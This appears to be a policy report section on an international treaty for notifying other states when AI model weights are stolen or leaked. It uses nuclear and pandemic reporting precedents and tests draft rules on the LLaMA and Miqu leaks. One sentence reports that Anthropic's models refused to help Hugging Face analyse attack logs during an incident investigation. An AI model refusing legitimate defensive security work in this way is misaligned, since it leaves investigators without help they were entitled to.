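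A Russian institute then set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source. European regulators asked to take measurements on site but did not get permission, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

Laboratory work came closer to identifying the source. Hopp and colleagues analysed an air filter from Vienna and found ruthenium that matched spent fuel from a type of Russian-designed civilian reactor. They judged Mayak, which routinely reprocesses such fuel, the most likely source. By June 2020, more than two and a half years after the release, no state had accepted responsibility.

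It is harder to say whether Russia broke the Early Notification Convention, which requires notification only if a release could be of radiological safety significance for another state. ASN wrote that no country had come forward "as required by the 1986 convention", while Rosatom argued that the possible dose was 20,000 times below the annual limit. ASN's own finding of no danger to health supports Rosatom's argument. The best reply is that a state has to judge the danger when a release begins, before it knows where the wind will carry it.

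Governments that detected the cloud were discreet too. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA shared its data on an internal system, and the public saw the report only after a leak. The Dutch regulator refused to release data because doing so could cause international tensions, according to the campaign group WISE. A government that discovers a theft or leak of model weights in another state may also stay quiet to avoid such tensions.

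### The dispute over China's first report of COVID-19

States can even disagree about whether one of them gave notice. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about unusual pneumonia cases, and the notices leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). The next day, the commission published a statement on 27 cases.

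In April, WHO (2020) published a timeline stating that the commission had "reported" the cluster on 31 December. In June, WHO (2020) replaced it with a more exact one. WHO's office in China had found the statement on the commission's website, and WHO's monitoring system had picked up a media report through ProMED, an outbreak alert service. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 and 2 January, and they provided it on 3 January.

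China's government maintains that it shared information in good time (National Health Commission, *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing*, 2025). In a favourable comparison, *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) counts 26 days from the first patient's illness to the notification of WHO, an improvement on the 87 days for SARS in 2003. On WHO's dates, however, China took longer than the 24 hours the IHR allowed to provide the information after the first request.

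What officials knew before 30 December, and why they did not pass it on, matters more than a day or two. China had built an expensive system to prevent another SARS, but it failed to produce an effective early response. Yang (2026) attributes this failure to institutional design, bureaucratic incentives and political control rather than to a single technical fault. A good reporting system is therefore weak evidence that a government will report.

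A treaty on weights can at least prevent disputes about what counts as notice. It should require the government to send the standard entry to the secretariat, which would log the time. A company's blog post or a ministry's press release should not count as notice.

### What South Africa's report of Omicron cost

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain had stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight southern African countries. WHO advised against such bans. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the variant was already spreading elsewhere when the bans hit the country that had announced it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for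 its skill at detecting variants.

South Africa did report, so the case does not show that bans make states hide outbreaks, but every other health ministry could see the consequences. Broberg (2020) had described the problem the year before in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*. The reporting state pays for surveillance and loses trade and tourism, while the benefit of early containment goes mostly to others. Broberg argues that it can be rational, particularly for a poor state, to say nothing and hope the outbreak fades.

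After a weight breach, the equivalent of a travel ban would be a foreign government's ministries dropping the company's models, or banks moving to a competitor. Some of these measures would be justified, because a thief who has the weights can search them for flaws. But a customer gains little security by moving to a competitor that is no better protected and has merely not reported a theft. A treaty could require governments to base restrictions on the flaws involved and to lift the restrictions once the company fixes them. The IHR already require states to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and states often ignore this, so the treaty rule alone would not reassure a government deciding whether to report.

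### How long notification takes

Most delays attract no publicity. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. It measures detection time from the first patient's symptoms to the day national authorities learned of the outbreak, and notification time from that day to the first report to WHO.

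| Median time | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Notification to WHO | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |

One study found that governments learned of outbreaks much sooner but took longer to tell WHO. It did not establish why, and it found no statistically significant link between notification time and national income, health spending or the type of disease. One possible reason is that officials who hear of an outbreak earlier have less evidence and spend longer checking it.

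WHO probably still heard sooner overall. Adding the two medians gives about 15 days in 2017 and 8 in 2019, although medians do not add exactly and many records lacked dates. An inspector who looked only at the second row would have criticised governments even though the whole system was probably getting faster.

A newer study, *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), measured how quickly health facilities reported outbreaks to officials in their own country. Across 83 outbreaks in 2024, the median notification time was zero days, meaning less than 24 hours, and 61 outbreaks (73.5 per cent) met the one-day target. Because these reports stayed within each country, the study gives no evidence that governments now tell WHO any faster. Health ministries supplied the data themselves, without an outside audit.

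For weights, the two stages are the company's report to its government and the government's notice to other states. The secretariat should publish the time each stage takes, because a combined figure could mask a slow second stage. Even then, the figures would miss the worst cases, which are those a government successfully hides. Impouma and colleagues faced the same limit, since they could study only outbreaks that reached WHO's records.

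WHO publishes little about individual delays. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) states that delays in notifying WHO and answering its requests continued in 2023, but gives no number. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, the health network Medicus Mundi International asked for more information on requests that states had not answered within 24 hours, and on why they had not.

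### Acting on reports from outside the government

Under the health regulations of 1969, WHO depended on each state to report its own outbreaks, and Broberg notes that states frequently did not. Article 9 of the 2005 version lets WHO also use reports from other sources, such as journalists, researchers or foreign governments. WHO assesses the report and asks the state concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the state then has 24 hours to reply. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, and if the state refuses, WHO should still tell other states when the risk is large enough.

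Through this procedure, WHO finds events it might otherwise learn of late or not at all. Impouma and colleagues report that in 2018 about a quarter of events in the African Region were officially reported to WHO after its regional office had found them by monitoring the media. The procedure also worked, though slowly, for the Wuhan cluster. WHO sent governments a detailed notice on 5 January, five days after its office had found the commission's statement.

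A version of Article 9 for stolen weights should keep sources' identities confidential by default. WHO may do so only where this is "duly justified". Under that rule, an intelligence service would not pass on a tip, and an engineer who reported a hidden theft could lose their job or face prosecution.

### Why a stolen model is easier to hide

Radiation and infected travellers cross borders, where other states can detect them. Swedish instruments exposed the accident at Chernobyl, and detectors across Europe picked up the ruthenium cloud. Thailand reported a laboratory-confirmed case of the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020 and Japan reported another two days later, so other states would soon have known of the disease even if Wuhan had published nothing.

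The theft of model weights produces nothing that other states can measure from a distance. The evidence is in the company's logs, and the first sign abroad may be an attack months later. Even then, the victim may be unable to tell which model the attacker used, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Foreign governments could also measure the ruthenium in their own air and decide, without Russia's help, that their citizens were safe, but no test on a hospital's computers can show that somebody holds a stolen model.

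A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose reporting a breach costs a government *C* and brings it help worth *B*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that others find out, which would cost it *P*. A government that considers only its own interests will report if:

*d* > (*C* − *B*) ÷ *P*

If *C* is 100, *B* is 20 and *P* is 200, the government reports only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, it reports only when *P* is above 800. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate four ways a treaty can encourage reporting: reduce the harm a state suffers by reporting, offer more help, make discovery more likely, and increase the harm a state suffers if its concealment is discovered. The ruthenium case is a warning against relying on discovery alone. The cloud was impossible to miss, but the convention sets no penalty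 for silence.

### Who could still reveal the theft

Several people and organisations outside the government might know of a hidden weight breach, though each has reasons to keep quiet.

- **Cloud providers** may notice a new customer renting many chips to run a very large model. They owe customers confidentiality, and a legitimate company running its own model can look much the same. A state with its own data centres does not need to rent at all.
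- **Other states' intelligence services** may find the file inside a thief's network. They will hesitate to reveal that they have access to that network, and some would rather copy the file than report it. A hostile service could also invent a breach to damage a foreign company.
- **Whistleblowers** can have the best evidence, because they may have seen the logs. A government that has classified the breach may treat their disclosure as a crime.
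- **The thief** may advertise the file or demand a ransom. Criminals also lie about what they have, and a state thief has every reason to keep quiet.

The proposed secretariat, a notice desk, would only forward what governments send. To use these sources, it would also need the power to ask questions, and the draft below limits that power.

> Anyone may report a suspected weight breach to the Secretariat, which shall keep the source's identity confidential unless the source agrees otherwise. If the report contains specific facts that the company or its government can check, the Secretariat shall send that government a question within six hours, leaving out details that could identify the source. The government shall consult the company's records and reply within 24 hours, stating whether a breach is confirmed, suspected or ruled out and what kind of evidence supports the answer. If it does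 not reply, the Secretariat shall inform all Parties of the question and the failure to reply. No State Party shall punish a person for reporting in good faith through this channel.

Suppose an engineer reports at 9 a.m. on Monday that intruders reached the weights and that officials have decided to say nothing. The secretariat asks the government about the report by 3 p.m., and the government has until 3 p.m. on Tuesday to answer. If it doesn't, every party learns that on Tuesday afternoon, without the secretariat having to decide whether the engineer was right.

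A government that wants to hide the theft can still answer "ruled out". That lie would be easier to prove later than deliberate silence, because the answer is specific and names the kind of evidence. Rivals could also use the channel to probe a company's security, so the report must contain facts that somebody can check. Governments will resist the last sentence of the draft most, since few will let employees take classified information to an international body. They might accept an independent domestic inspector who receives such reports and must forward the question.

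### Lowering the cost of reporting

Broberg argues for rewarding the weakest states when they comply, because punishment encourages states to suppress information. WHO (2020) reports that the chair of the committee reviewing the IHR after COVID-19 similarly said that some countries were reluctant to report early and that incentives or other approaches were needed.

Protection from liability is the cheapest incentive, and the domestic law described earlier would provide some by stopping courts from treating a prompt report as an admission of fault. It would not prevent lost customers or a falling share price, which a company may fear more than a lawsuit. Foreign courts would also ignore the protection unless their governments had joined the treaty.

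A sharp cut-off also discourages late reports. If protection ended after 24 hours, a company that realised on the third day that it should have reported would have a strong reason never to do so. Fines that rise each day are better because a company that is already late still saves money by reporting sooner.

Offering help in return for a report works best when the government lacks the help it needs. A small country that hosts a data centre may want investigators, and might report a breach to get them. The United States has its own investigators and would mainly want foreign police to seize servers and foreign companies to search their logs. Either government may refuse outside experts because they would see how very valuable model weights are protected. Cash compensation would be a mistake, since it would pay a rich developer for poor security and give it less reason to improve.

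### Reciprocity

States often keep a promise because they want others to keep theirs. This incentive applies to the United States and China, which both have developers whose model weights are worth stealing, but it is weak between most other pairs of states. A country with no frontier developer would rarely have breaches at its own companies to report, so it cannot credibly threaten to withhold notices of them.

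Reciprocity also requires each state to be able to tell whether the other is cooperating. If a state sends no notices for two years, it may have good security or it may be hiding thefts and leaks. A government that wrongly suspects concealment might stop reporting its own incidents, which would harm hospital patients and bank customers in the other country.

Governments should therefore tie benefits to something easier to observe than notices, such as whether a state answers the secretariat's questions. A state that refused could lose access to shared test results or joint investigations. It should still receive warnings, because its citizens did not decide to refuse.

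### Penalties and audits

Penalties should apply only to concealing a breach, because penalizing the breach itself would discourage reporting. As the calculation above shows, a penalty has to be enormous to deter concealment if discovery is unlikely. A powerful state may also refuse to pay or leave the treaty. The 2024 amendments to the IHR created a committee of states to improve implementation. Some governments had wanted stronger powers to enforce compliance, but the committee's role is to consult and assist.

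Audits raise the chance that a concealed breach will be discovered. Suppose auditors visit one frontier developer in five each year and find half of the concealed breaches where they look. A concealed breach then has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year. If each year's chance is independent, the cumulative chance takes five years to pass the 40 per cent in the earlier example, and by then the model will probably be obsolete. Visiting every developer annually would raise the chance to 50 per cent in the first year. This is affordable because there are so few frontier developers.

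The auditors must come from outside the government they are checking. In the same WHO report that recorded continuing delays, 194 of 196 states had submitted their annual self-assessment, so reporting can be late even when nearly every state submits one. The auditors should compare companies' access logs with the government's record of breaches it decided not to report, which would not require seeing the weights.

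Auditors cannot find what a company never logged, and a government that wanted to hide a theft could help the company alter its records. Auditors would also be attractive targets for spies. The United States would not let Chinese officials inspect OpenAI, and China would not let Americans inspect DeepSeek, so each side would have to accept auditors from third countries.

Foreign regulators can put pressure on a home government to report without relying on its honesty. If the US government knows that a developer following the EU Code will report a theft or leak to the EU anyway, it gains little by staying silent. It could still cite national security to forbid the company from reporting. Small countries would struggle to impose the same duty, because a developer might leave their markets rather than accept it.

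## Testing the rules on the LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The two best-known leaks of model weights are those of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu in January 2024. Neither leak could be concealed, because the files appeared on public sites. Enough is known about both to test the redrafted theft rule, the redrafted effects rule and the decision instrument on real events.

Neither LLaMA nor Miqu would give a thief much today, now that capable open-weight models are available. James reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack, it used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyse the logs after Anthropic's models refused. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say open-weight models are closing the AI capability gap between China and the United States. We can therefore use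 the old leaks to test how the rules work, but not to judge how dangerous a leak would be now.

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence. Approved applicants received a link and downloaded the files to their own computers.

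On 3 March somebody posted LLaMA on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a peer-to-peer download, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The fullest account of what followed comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to spread the model and later published an interview about it under the name shawwn. The torrent was going to take Presser more than 16 hours to download. But the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker was among the first files to arrive. The leaker had apparently included it by accident, and it still worked.

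Meta's servers then delivered the model to Presser at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models come to about 236 gigabytes, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed. Presser publicized the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. About 90 minutes later Presser had put a full copy on a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for downloads.

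Presser gives a specific, first-hand account but could only guess who the leaker was. It was most likely someone Meta had approved, and Presser expected the company to identify that person from the link.

Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. It said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The Verge reported on 8 March that Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, had compared the leaked files with an official copy and found that they matched.

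Meta tried to remove copies. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted an early takedown notice that called one copy an "unauthorized distribution". On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's download script. GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the linked network. The script only fetched the files from elsewhere, so removing it did not affect the torrent.

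On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what risks it had assessed beforehand and which takedown notices it had sent. They also put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread.

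Experts told VentureBeat that the senators' letter threatened open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Whether or not their criticism was fair, the senators were still asking for basic facts 95 days after the leak.

### How Miqu leaked

VentureBeat reported that a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, and that an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. The file list in *miqu-1-70b* shows three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning they were compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits.

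The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Others suspected that Mistral had posted the file itself, since the company often released models without announcing them.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on about 31 January. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that may show which customer received a copy. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B in September 2023.

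Miqu was old but still good. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly published model.

Mistral did not demand the leaked model's removal. Mensch instead proposed an edit to its Hugging Face page with the comment "Might consider attribution", and the files were still there ten months later. Meanwhile, another user had converted the model back to full-length numbers. On 7 February, BarraHome complained in *Ethical issue(s)* that the converted copy was "Stolen from Mistral", and the user who had made the copy closed the complaint that day.

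People also built new models from the conversion. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks three overlapping blocks of the conversion's layers to make a larger model, though its page recommends Mistral's official models instead. Mistral's tolerance of the leak was sensible for an old model that had already spread, but when a leaked model is dangerous, a company should not be able to decide on behalf of other countries to tolerate the leak.

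### Whether a licensee's leak counts

Both leaks probably came from people outside the developer who had legitimate access. Either developer could have argued that no weight breach had occurred because its weights were never really closed. Meta had announced LLaMA as a public release, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly".

The better test is whether the developer still decided who could have a copy before the leak. Meta approved applicants one by one and Mistral chose its early customers, so both leaks should count. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty to report by storing its weights with partners with poor security.

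The redrafted theft rule applies when a usable copy "has left the control of its authorised holder", so it covers these cases only if approved recipients count as authorised holders. If Meta was the only authorised holder of LLaMA, the copy left its control lawfully when an approved researcher downloaded it, and the later posting did not trigger the duty. A clearer condition would be that a usable copy is available to someone the developer did not authorise to have it.

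A developer could also try to forgive a leak afterwards, as Mensch came close to doing when he asked for attribution. The rule should therefore depend on whether the person had permission at the time of publishing. Otherwise, a company could end its government's duty to notify other states with a post on social media.

Making leaks like these notifiable may make developers less willing to share weights with researchers. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that the LLaMA leak was likely to damage trust between companies and academics. A duty to notify that covered every model would add to that damage, so it matters how well each rule excludes harmless models.

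### The rules on days 1, 3 and 30

Day 1 is the day the files appeared, 3 March 2023 for LLaMA and about 28 January 2024 for Miqu. The theft rule leaves the definition of "covered weights" to a separate article, so the test treats both models as covered. Each cell gives the result and the fact that decides it.

| | Theft rule | Effects rule | Decision instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA, day 1** | Notify: a usable copy is public | Notify: nobody has ruled out harm abroad | Notify: nobody has tested for dangerous abilities, and unknown answers score 2 |
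| **LLaMA, day 3** | Notify: copies are spreading | Notify: early users' opinions prove little | Notify: still no proper tests |
| **LLaMA, day 30** | Notify: copies are still public | Notify: experts disagree about fraud | No notice: tests would probably score capability at 0 |
| **Miqu, day 1** | No notice: the owner is unknown | No notice: the owner is unknown | No notice: the owner is unknown |
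| **Miqu, day 3** | No notice: Mistral may have released it | No notice: Mistral may have released it | No notice: Mistral may have released it |
| **Miqu, day 30** | Notify: Mistral has confirmed the leak | No notice: Mixtral offers much the same | No notice: tests would probably score capability at 0 |

#### LLaMA

On day 1, LLaMA scores the maximum of 10 points on the instrument. Three questions score 2 each because the files ran, the model had no trained refusals to remove, and anyone could have a copy. The other two also score 2 each because officials did not know how dangerous the model was or how its dangerous abilities compared with those of open models.

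Waiting two days for users' opinions would have misled officials. Until 5 March, most people who discussed LLaMA on Twitter thought it was poor. That day, Presser found that Meta's default settings were causing the poor results. They made the choice of words too random and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. Presser judged that, with better settings, LLaMA was close to GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known earlier model. Officials would have needed test results from people who knew how to get the best performance from a model, preferably before the leak.

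Opinions about who could run LLaMA went out of date just as quickly. Biderman told The Verge that hardware would be the main limit, since most people did not own the machines needed for the largest version. Two days after the article appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on ordinary computers.

On day 30, the effects rule still favours a notice, because experts disagreed about fraud and the rule is to presume harm until the evidence shows otherwise. The Verge quoted Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but there seemed to be no documented cases. Their evidence was better, but a lack of documented cases does not prove that large-scale fraud was unlikely.

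The instrument gives a different result only because it does not define "serious harm". If the term means attacks on essential services and mass-casualty weapons, LLaMA would probably score 0 for capability, and no notice would be required. If it includes large-scale fraud, as the effects rule does, an official could give LLaMA 1 point for help to experts. With 2 points each for completeness, safeguards and holder, and 1 for open models, the total would be 8, which requires a notice.

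The instrument should therefore use the effects rule's definition of harm and compare what the model can do with what criminals can already do. The senators showed that LLaMA would write a letter from a "son" asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write. But swindlers wrote such letters long before either model existed, so a score of 0 is defensible on this comparison.

#### Miqu

On days 1 and 3, none of the three rules would have led to a notice, because no government had good reason to think it owed one. French officials could have asked Mistral, which could have compared the file with its own models and looked for the watermark. The date when Mistral first recognised the file is not public.

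The proposed procedure for outside reports would have helped in the Miqu case. If someone had reported the file on day 1, the secretariat could have had France's answer on day 2 or early on day 3, before Mensch's statement on about day 4.

By day 30 the leak was certain, and the theft rule would require a notice. The effects rule would not, because a criminal who wanted a model like Miqu could already download Mixtral. Under the instrument, Mixtral's availability is not quite enough to rule out a notice, since Miqu beat Mixtral on some tests, so the result depends on a capability score. Early users compared Miqu with other models on general tests, including one on which it approached GPT-4, but those tests did not measure whether Miqu could help with a cyberattack. Without better tests, officials would have to score capability as unknown and send the notice.

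### Who would have notified whom

The United States would have owed the notice about LLaMA, because Meta is an American company. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, so no bank or hospital should have relied on it, and the United States would not have needed to call any state directly about such reliance. It would have sent the short entry to all parties. If Meta had traced the link to a recipient abroad, the United States would have needed to call that person's government, which might have owed a notice of its own.

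The US government would first have had to hear from Meta, and today's state laws would not require Meta to report such a leak. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token, or piece of text:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23

The threshold in California and New York is about 180 times higher.

It is less clear which countries would have to give notice of the Miqu leak. France would because Mistral is French, and so would the customer's country, which Mistral did not name. Paragraph 2 of the theft rule also covers "weights on computers in its territory". Hugging Face is American, so the United States might have to send a third notice about a file that it knew less about than Mistral did. On the same reading, every country where somebody had downloaded the model would have to send one too.

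That is a drafting mistake. Paragraph 2 should cover the computers from which the weights were stolen or leaked, but not every computer that later holds a copy. A country that hosts a copy has the job of helping to remove it, and it needs to receive a notice rather than send one.

### What a notice would have added

If the company and the government had each had 24 hours to report, other states could have heard about the LLaMA leak by 5 March, three days before The Verge published Di Ferrante's comparison. A notice would have confirmed that the files were genuine, stated that the model had not been trained to refuse requests, and listed known copies. It would also have given foreign governments an office to question at a time when Meta was not answering journalists.

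It would have done less for containment. Meta closed its link within two hours without any government's help, and a replacement was online about 90 minutes later. A removal order could have reached Cloudflare and GitHub much sooner than Meta's notice of 20 March, but the torrent would have survived. Presser's download speeds suggest that the most useful early step would have been for Meta to cancel the leaker's link as soon as the torrent appeared, forcing users back to a download of more than 16 hours.

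Any continuing duty would have ended quite soon, because Meta released Llama 2, a better model than the leaked one, 137 days after the leak. It published the model for free on 18 July 2023, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

After the Miqu leak, Mensch posted publicly most of what a notice would contain: where the model came from, how old it was and that the copy was compressed. A confidential notice could have added the customer's name and whether the employee who leaked the model had access to anything more valuable. Only the customer's government and Mistral's other partners would have had much use for those facts.

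A formal notice about Miqu might have done harm. The draft takedown rule would have required the United States to order Hugging Face to remove an old model that its owner was content to leave online. A removal order should be compulsory only when the decision instrument requires a notice.

### A theft with no public sign

The hypothetical theft used to compare deadlines is a harder case, because no file appears in public. An intruder copies a company's best model on day 0, the company discovers the intrusion on day 9, and investigators confirm the copying on day 20.

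| | Theft rule | Effects rule | Decision instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Days 1 and 3** | No notice: nobody knows | No notice: nobody knows | No notice: nobody knows |
| **Day 9** | Notify: the evidence does not rule out copying | Notify: nobody has ruled out harm abroad | Notify: the model is listed, or scores at least 7 |
| **Day 30** | Notify: investigators have confirmed copying | Notify: no open model matches it | Notify: same reasons as on day 9 |

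The model scores at least 7 if it is not on the government's list but could help at least experts to cause serious harm. It gets 1 point for capability, 2 for completeness, 2 for the holder and 2 for open models, even if its safeguards would take months to remove.

The three rules give the same answer on every day, so which one the government follows matters less here than whether it follows any. A notice would also be far more useful than it was for LLaMA, because by day 11 other states could learn of a theft they might never discover themselves.

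A government is also least likely to send this notice, because silence may keep the loss secret. Silence about the LLaMA leak would have gained the United States almost nothing, since the files were already on 4chan.

The breach at Fireworks AI shows how the rules can fail even when a company is willing to disclose a breach. Fireworks began notifying customers on 7 October, the day after it discovered the intrusion, according to 林. One of them, the software company Notion, then published a notice for its own users, Greig reported. The news therefore reached Notion and then its users because of contracts and reputation, without a treaty. But a government that accepted Fireworks' mistaken first statement would have sent no notice under any of the three rules until the correction on 9 November.

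### The most defensible rule

The decision instrument gives the most defensible answers, but only if someone has tested the model. Officials would not spend months on updates about two leaks that added little danger, but they would still have to give notice of the secret theft. The instrument's reasons are also the easiest to check, because a reviewer can see which of the five scores decided the outcome.

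The theft rule works better when nobody has tested the model, because it requires only that a copy has been stolen or leaked, which is often all officials know on the first day. In March 2023 no government was routinely testing such models, so the instrument would have treated LLaMA much as the theft rule does, but with more paperwork. The effects rule is the weakest trigger of the three, because whether it would have covered LLaMA depends on which expert officials believe. Its definition of harm is still the best available and should go into the instrument.

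The evidence for this ranking is thin. Two leaks of fairly harmless models can show whether a rule would require too many notices, but not whether it would catch a dangerous leak. The third case is hypothetical, and any sensible rule would require notice of it, so it does little to help rank the rules.

All three rules fail when no government knows whose weights have leaked. Developers can make that less likely by giving every licensee a watermarked copy, as Mistral apparently did, and by keeping a confidential record of who received which copy. When an unidentified model appears online, the government of the host's country should send samples to the likely developers and their governments on the first day.

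The rules also fail when a government relies on a company's mistaken account, or knows the truth and hides it. Outsiders such as Di Ferrante could check the LLaMA leak, but a secret theft leaves no public file to compare.
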